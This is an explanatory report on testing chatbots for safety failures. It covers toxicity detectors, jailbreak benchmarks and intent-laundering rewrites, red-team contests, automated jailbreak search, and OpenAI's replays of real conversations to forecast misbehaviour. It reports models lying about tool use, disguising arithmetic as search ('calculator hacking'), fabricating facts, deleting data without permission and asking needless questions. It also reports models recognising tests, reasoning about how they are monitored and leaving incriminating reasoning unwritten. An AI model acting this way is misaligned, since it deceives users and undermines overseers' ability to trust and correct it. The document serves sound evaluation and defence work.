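Even test inputs that nobody chose to defeat a particular model can differ from what users type. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured this difference for toxicity detectors, programs that flag abusive or otherwise harmful text. They randomly sampled the first messages people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in 2023. After cleaning and labelling, they had 10,166 messages, of which about 7% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

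Most detectors at the time came from work on social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and may phrase a toxic request in friendly words. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective, another widely used tool, caught 2.7%. A third detector, HateBERT, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

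The researchers then trained the same small language model separately on different collections of labelled text. When trained on six older datasets combined, it caught 37.2% of toxic messages and 5.1% of jailbreak attempts. When trained on half of the Vicuna messages, it caught 68.7% of toxic messages and 83.5% of jailbreak attempts. Combining the six older datasets also gave a lower F1 score (42.7) than using the best of them alone (51.6), so more data from other sources did not make up for the lack of data from chatbot users.

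Some advantage was to be expected because the training and test messages came from the same two weeks of the same demonstration. Nearly all were in English, and the study did not cover later messages in a conversation. Today's detectors are also much newer than those in the study. For the pharmacy chain, the result is mainly a warning to test both its filter and its automated grader on real pharmacy conversations before relying on them.

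Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examine AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of harmful requests that Kaur compared with ordinary queries. They argue that the requests are full of phrases that signal bad intent, such as "without getting caught", which a real attacker would avoid. To test how much those phrases matter, they had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite each request to remove the alarming language but keep the harmful purpose. They then sent both versions to ten models. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers, and it counted a rewritten request as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and usable in practice.

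| Test set | Average success rate, original wording | Average success rate, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

StrongREJECT is a third set, which Golchin and Wetter had not used when they designed the rewriting. When they let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts a few times, success rates reached 90% to 100% on every model.

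A low failure rate on the original sets is therefore better evidence of how well a model recognises alarming words than of how it treats harmful purposes. The higher rates are no better as estimates of risk in use, because the new requests were written by a language model rather than sampled from real attackers. Golchin and Wetter claim that attackers avoid overt language, but they support this with argument and earlier literature and did not compare the prompts with a log of attacks. The same model also rewrote the requests and judged the answers, which is another weakness, although they checked its judgements against people's.

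The models in those earlier tests, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are no longer the newest. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran four families of automated attack on three newer Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an earlier version that covered two of the three, found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working, while attacks that adapted over repeated attempts still succeeded. A developer who tested such a model only with a fixed list of known disguises would see very few failures and might conclude that the model was hard to break.

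### New tactics and variants of old ones

Developers can enlarge an adversarial set by adding new tactics or variants of existing ones. A tactic is a way of getting around the rules, such as posing as a doctor. The pharmacy's testers could write three variants of that tactic by posing as a dentist, a nurse and a vet. Burying a request late in a long, friendly conversation would be a new tactic, which may exploit a different weakness.

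*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected attack tactics from chatbot users who had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for messages that a moderation tool had flagged, and kept about 17,000 that drew harmful answers from a lightly protected model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the full set for those tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers merged by similar definition into 5,688 distinct tactics, each used about 19 times on average.

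The number of groups depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one, and on how many messages the researchers examined. They found only 162 groups in prompts from PAIR, a method in which a language model writes and revises attacks, but they examined just 400 of those prompts. The sample also leaves out any attack that the moderation tool missed or that failed on the lightly protected model. It is therefore a good source of test ideas, but it cannot show how common each tactic is.

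An attack method can have a high success rate without finding varied attacks. On Vicuna, an automated method called AutoDAN found a successful attack for 89% of harmful requests, close to the 93% for attacks built from the collected tactics. The researchers then measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five clearly different attacks on the same request within 30 tries, and averaged the five results. AutoDAN averaged 19%, because it almost never found a second attack, while the collected tactics averaged 88%. Once developers had blocked AutoDAN's one attack on a request, they would have had little more to learn from the method.

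The variety of tactics usually matters more than the number of tests for finding unknown failures. Suppose the pharmacy chain can run 1,000 attacks, and 1% of all tactics would work on its chatbot. If its testers write 50 variants of each of 20 randomly chosen tactics, they have an 18% chance of including a tactic that works. With two variants of each of 500 tactics, the chance is over 99%. If a working tactic succeeds in only one variant out of ten, the broad set would still find a failure about 61% of the time, and the narrow one about 18%. In practice, the chain would struggle to think of 500 tactics, which is one reason to look for them in chat logs.

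Variants are useful after a fix. If the developers stop the chatbot from trusting a customer who claims to be a doctor, a dozen variants of that claim will show whether they repaired the weakness or only blocked one wording. The variants belong in the regression set.

Public test sets contain many accidental variants. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. When they merged prompts with very similar meanings, 207 remained. If a test on those 207 finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%, compared with Kaur's 0.57% for all 520.

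Counts of discovered attacks raise the same question. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a two-day event run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The results were unpublished when the article appeared, so outsiders could not tell whether the 139 were separate tactics or variants of a few.

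### Renewing attacks through contests and automation

Public contests are one source of new attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with a focus on AI agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The company uses attacks from its contests in its own tests and keeps the test items private so they stay out of models' training data.

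Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke a model's rules 157,308 times. The success rate per message was 2.8%, ranging from 0.3% for the hardest model to break to 11.4% for the easiest. Of the participants, 1,179 (26%) managed at least one break. Neither rate describes ordinary users, who are not competing for prizes. Participants can also reuse a tactic that works, so the 157,308 breaks may represent far fewer weaknesses.

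Companies have also begun to automate the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders to find them through bug bounties, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or beat all the participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on October 6. It compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September, in which participants attacked its biological weapons classifiers, the filters meant to block help with such weapons.

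Anvil, a system built on Claude, did better than people in 23 of 24 tests within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 gives more detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in those 23 tests and an equally severe one in the other. In one bounty, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, plus weaker ones for three others. In a separate test of information leaks, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

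Anthropic judged its own system against its own bounties, and the main comparison covered one kind of safeguard. That comparison measured how bad the worst break found was, which a developer looking for flaws needs to know. It did not measure how many different tactics the system and the bounty participants each found, so people may still discover weaknesses that the system misses. It also doesn't show how often real attackers would succeed.

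If searches of this kind become cheap, developers will have less reason to rely on old attacks. They could run a new search against every version of a system, which would remove much of the unfairness of comparing versions using attacks collected against only one. Old attacks would still be useful as regression tests.

### Fixed prompts, attacks and ordinary use compared

NIST has tested the same applications with written prompts, deliberate attacks and supervised everyday use. Five organisations submitted seven applications to ARIA 0.1, the first pilot of its evaluation programme, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's dietary needs, and plan a trip.

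Each task had three levels of testing. In model testing, the application answered prompts written in advance: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. Red teamers tried to make the application reveal forbidden information or withhold permitted information. Field testers used it for the task until they had what they needed. Expert annotators then assessed 508 of the resulting conversations.

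NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, each on a different task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not do its job validly and reliably. The table shows the scores based on the annotators' judgements.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
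| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

NIST warns that comparing one application with another is not meaningful, so the table's scores can only be compared within a row. The written prompts produced much lower risk scores than people did for the trip planner and the television guide, but a much higher score for the meal planner. The meal planner's score was probably higher because its eight prompts combined a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for nearly raw meat in one conversation, while field testers asked about their own meals. A short, fixed list of prompts can therefore make an application look safe or dangerous depending on what the prompts happen to contain.

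Red teaming gave higher scores than field testing in all three rows, by less than half a point. For the television guide, the field testers' own questionnaires gave a risk score of 5.00, compared with the annotators' 3.58. The testers found the answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, as one would expect from an application that withholds too much. They did not complain of spoilers, and the score on that question was 0. For the other two applications, the testers saw less risk than the annotators did.

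The pharmacy chain could use the same three methods in its pilot, though it should not expect their results to agree. It could use written prompts to test for known dangers, a red team to test the rules, and a short questionnaire for customers who received a safe but useless answer.

The pilot is too small to establish which level finds the most. Its scores combine several judgements and are not failure rates, and NIST lists measuring uncertainty as work still to do. The central question was whether an application had broken its rules, and trained annotators marked 111 of 964 initial assessments "unable to determine".

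## Forecasts checked against production: replaying real conversations through a new model

NIST's pilot compared three ways of testing an application but had no record of general use to check them against. A company whose chatbot is already public can replay recent conversations through a new model to forecast how often that model will break each rule, then count how often it does after release. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, and its researchers tried it on a series of ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

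### How a replay works

The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, which no user sees.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything important to their list, write a grader for each item and freeze the graders. The share of replies a grader flags is the forecast failure rate. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates.

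Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to move its chatbot to a newer language model. It could take last month's warfarin conversation, stop at the question about the sore back, and let the new model answer. Nobody would have to think of testing warfarin in advance. However, the old model wrote the earlier replies, and the customer might have written something different if the new model had asked about other medicines at the start. OpenAI's researchers tried simulating several rounds of conversation in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

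### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

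The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

The researchers compared the replay with two other forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of production conversations that earlier models had handled badly. They converted scores on this set into production rates by fitting a line for each category to the scores and production rates of the three earlier models. The other forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

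The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

The replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In the disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

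Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism. All four models passed every extremism item, so the test set predicted no change, while the rate in production rose or fell by factors of 2.5 to 18. But the production rates were tiny, between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so the replay's correct predictions on extremism depended on very few failures. Without extremism, the replay would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven out of ten.

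A developer deciding whether to release a model also doesn't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the results across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, are closer to what the developer could expect. The replay was right in 20 of the 27 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%), a smaller advantage than 92% against 54%.

A difficult test set can mislead. On the items about help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed slightly more often than GPT-5.2 (2.9% compared with 2.1%), but in production the failure rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, the rate the replay had forecast. GPT-5.4 may have done worse on the conversations that earlier models had failed and better on the rest.

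### Predicting the rate

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates also correlated strongly across categories (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model.

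The forecast of no change is therefore a tougher test, and the replay did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed number of failures. Five categories illustrate why the replay fell short, with rates given per 100,000 replies.

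| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production (the "no change" forecast) | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay showed in advance that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use three times as often as GPT-5.2, which could not have been predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Under the researchers' scoring rule, these two results almost cancel out, so the overall verdict depends heavily on a few categories.

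The replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The researchers attribute this partly to a constant bias in the simulation, which matters most when little else has changed.

The replay gave a better rate estimate than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the statistical evidence is modest. After seeing the production results, the researchers found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. The correction made those estimates more accurate and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers do not present the result as confirmatory.

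OpenAI later tried to cancel out the constant bias. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two simulations. A flaw that affects both models equally drops out of the comparison. The pharmacy chain could do the same, starting from the current chatbot's measured failure rate and using the difference between the two replays to forecast the change.

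### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The replay's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before launch. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit's ability to find others remains largely untested.

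For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast may have missed either because people started asking GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation didn't run the model the way the real product does.

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers replayed its own conversations through it to separate the effect of the test environment from the effect of using older conversations. The model and conversations matched production, so any difference in failure rates had to come from the test environment or from chance. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the difference between them came from the older conversations.

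The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the production system's, which they have since corrected. A developer that replays realistic conversations through a simplified copy of its product could make the same mistake.

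The two errors can also partly cancel, so one accurate forecast is weak evidence that the simulation is sound. Replaying the current model's own conversations is a better check, and a developer can do it before each release. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors on misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

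Newer conversations may reduce the other error. The researchers had drawn the old conversations from a long period, which can give a broader mix. They later found that the typical failure rate varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models. Changes in what people asked may not fully explain this variation, because OpenAI also altered the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers still suggest using the most recent traffic. For the pharmacy, a December replay should probably use conversations from November, when people ask about colds, rather than from July. But a shorter period contains fewer conversations, which makes estimates for rare failures noisier.

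### Whether the model recognises the test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real people wrote the messages.

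OpenAI's researchers measured this with GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the conversations for two signs of awareness: explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, and metagaming, which means reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

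| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copy labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

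The traditional tests were easy to spot because they included mathematics competition problems and coding tasks that asked for a file called "solution.py", and the detector relied largely on such formatting. The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from production. OpenAI notes that many of its usual evaluations use real traffic and avoid this problem. The result therefore supports testing with real conversations, whether or not the developer samples them at random.

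A model that can identify a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. The monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning flagged awareness of being tested as affecting its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays, but they could only detect this in what the model had written down.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

Many AI systems now act as agents, which edit files, run programs and send messages. Replaying an agent's task is difficult because the files and services it used have since changed. It can also be dangerous, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

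OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A language model acting as judge then compared a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

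The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the 49.5% applies to that judge and those tasks. In the replay for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer model as the judge, the figure was 42%. That replay forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. This supports the method, although some of the replayed tasks came from a late version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

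The replay for the next major model is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks.

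When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, but it cannot rule it out, because the analysis relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Because several models had produced the original tasks, OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. The mix of models is a fair objection to the 0.76% figure, but it does not explain why Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as Sol on identical tasks.

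### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside an AI company rarely have access to its users' conversations. OpenAI therefore repeated its experiment with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published.

The researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecast failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The researchers also predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are somewhat useful to an outside auditor, but not accurate enough to decide between two models on their own.

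Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to production's. The conversations predate that model by more than a year, so old messages can reveal new faults in a new model.

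Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

With WildChat, errors in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting. The pharmacy chain would find few WildChat conversations like the one about warfarin.

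Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to look for serious misalignment. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether the methods agreed because ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations, or because Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about refusals. If the second explanation is right, an auditor who used both methods would have less independent evidence than the agreement suggests.

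### Conversations that nobody has had yet

A developer with a first prototype has no conversations to replay. The pharmacy chain could borrow some from a public collection or another service, but it would have to guess how closely they resemble its own customers' conversations. Before general release, it could replay its pilot conversations, which would give a forecast for people like the pilot's volunteers.

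New features cause a similar problem. If the old chatbot accepts only text, its records contain no photographs of pill packets, so replaying them gives no estimate of how the new chatbot will handle such photographs. The same is true of a new group of users. OpenAI's researchers had good results when moving from one GPT-5 model to the next, but they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

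Replay also understates how much attackers adapt to a new model. The old records contain attacks that people tried on the old chatbot, and those people may have dropped an approach that would work on the new one, so testers still have to attack the new model directly.

Replays also cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its current replays to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A random sample of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Yet that failure would happen about ten times a month in a product with 100 million monthly conversations.

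### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test passes, but it doesn't distinguish a prompt that nearly caused a failure from one that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that difference by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly generated reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand prompts may all receive safe replies even though a few have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a failure. Among 100,000 similar prompts, some will probably have a higher chance.

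To estimate how much worse, the researchers take the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten prompts and extend the line to a larger n.

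Under this formula, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests 1,000 attempts to get a prescription medicine and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of success (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance (10⁻³). Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If that continues, it will be 2.25 for one attempt in 10,000 (a 0.6% chance) and about 1.69 for one in 100,000 (a 2% chance). The chain should then expect the most effective of 100,000 attempts to work about once in 50 tries.

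A developer may care more about whether any failure occurs at all. For prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.001% chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to cause a failure.

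The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error for a safety decision, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

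On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, although the large errors mostly involved very small probabilities. Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and checked them for a telling keyword. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

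The method assumes that test prompts and production prompts come from the same distribution, so it can extrapolate to more prompts of the same kind but doesn't correct for a mismatch between the two. It also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. The researchers checked it only up to about 1,000 times the test set's size, and a public chatbot may receive far more prompts than that. Because the line depends on ten prompts, a different sample could give a noticeably different forecast.

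Replayed conversations could supply the realistic prompts this method needs. Generating hundreds of replies to every prompt would take a lot of compute, but Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

Another option is importance sampling, in which developers search for inputs that cause the rare failure and then reduce each one's weight to match how often it would occur naturally. Wu and Hilton (2025) found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this worked better on small models than either ordinary sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal calculations. To apply it to a public chatbot, developers would need to know how common each kind of input is among real users. The pharmacy chain could start estimating that only once its pilot was running.

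## Observation of deployed systems: turning user behaviour into new tests

Once the pilot is running, the pharmacy chain's developers can replay real conversations and also turn them into test items to run on every version. This takes work because most logged conversations are routine, some contain private details, and none comes with a correct answer.

### From a conversation to a test item

Suppose a customer in the pilot mentions a stomach ulcer and, thirty messages later, asks what to take for a headache. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can make an ulcer bleed. The developers had already fixed this mistake for customers on warfarin, so their repair was evidently too narrow.

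To find such conversations, the chain needs both a random sample and a flagged one. With a failure rate of 0.45%, 200 random conversations contain about one failure on average, so pharmacists would spend most of their time reading good answers. They find failures faster among conversations flagged by a filter, an automated grader or an unhappy customer. The usual mistake is to pool the two samples, which makes the failure rate too high because flagged conversations fail far more often than the rest. Developers can correct the rate later only if they recorded how they chose each conversation.

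Next, the developers remove identifying details. Software can find most names and addresses, but a rare illness combined with a branch and a date may still identify someone. Removing too much ruins the test, because a customer's age, pregnancy or kidney disease can determine which medicine is safe. It is often better to change a detail than to delete it. For example, the developers could change a customer's age from 71 to 74, then have a pharmacist confirm that the right answer is still the same. Developers can practise on public data first. When outside researchers used Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, Anthropic had them try their settings on the public WildChat dataset before the tool was used on any Claude user's data.

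Software can then group similar conversations. Anthropic's Clio tool extracts "facets" from each conversation so the company can study patterns of use, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). Grouping by topic would put the ulcer conversation among hundreds of harmless questions about headaches. To build tests, developers should instead group conversations by the mistake the chatbot made, which would put the ulcer customer with the one on warfarin and perhaps another with kidney disease. Developers who work through the largest groups first may never reach a small group of dangerous failures, so they should rank groups by severity as well as size.

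The developers now write down the general pattern, which here might be "A customer mentions an illness or medicine that makes a common remedy unsafe, and at least ten messages later asks about a complaint usually treated with that remedy." A pattern that named only ulcers would repeat the mistake they made with warfarin. A pattern as broad as "drug safety" would omit the long gap between the two messages, which may be what caused the failure. Developers can check the pattern by writing a few new conversations from it and running them on the version that failed. If that version passes nearly all of them, the pattern has probably left out the cause.

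Pharmacists then have to agree on the right response. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends scoring each requirement separately as a pass or a fail, and testing for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. For the ulcer conversation, the pharmacists might ask whether the reply avoids ibuprofen, whether it mentions the ulcer, and whether it offers the customer something useful. They should give their verdicts before discussing them. The chain could keep the items on which they disagree and report them separately, because dropping them all would remove the borderline cases.

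Removing near-duplicates takes judgement too. "Can I take two of these at once?" and "Can I take twelve of these at once?" differ by one word, and a program that compares wording might delete one even though they need different answers. The chain should leave duplicates in the representative sample, because the sample has to reflect how often customers ask the same question.

The last step is to assign each item to a set. The ulcer conversation belongs in the regression set, because the developers read it to fix the fault. A conversation about kidney disease that follows the same pattern could go into the held-out set, where it would test whether the repair works beyond the cases the developers saw. Reworded copies of one conversation must all go into the same set, or the developers will have seen the held-out items in another form. Training a model on held-out items can also spoil them.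 Anthropic, for example, trains its models partly on conversations from users who have agreed to it. A company that does this has to remove its held-out conversations, and close copies of them, from the training data.

As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-message tests. By the rule of three, a system that passes all of 100 independent items could still have a failure rate of up to about 3% on items of that kind, at 95% confidence.

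### OpenAI's mental health tests

OpenAI's work on mental health in 2025 shows much of this process at a large scale. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) added that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI also described a danger outside its existing work on self-harm. A person who felt invincible after two nights without sleep might say they could drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might respond with curiosity instead of telling them to rest.

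Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations were. With help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad responses, changed the model, and built a test set of over 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three areas. The table compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the October 3 update. The reductions on the hard tests are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

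| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Hard-test score, August and October | Reduction in failures on the hard test | Estimated reduction in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% | 94% | about 80% |

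At these rates, finding 100 messages that suggested psychosis or mania would take a random sample of about a million. OpenAI therefore relied on hard tests as well as production data. It warned that its estimates could change significantly, because small differences in how it detects such rare conversations have a large effect on them. A detector that catches most of these conversations also flags many harmless ones.

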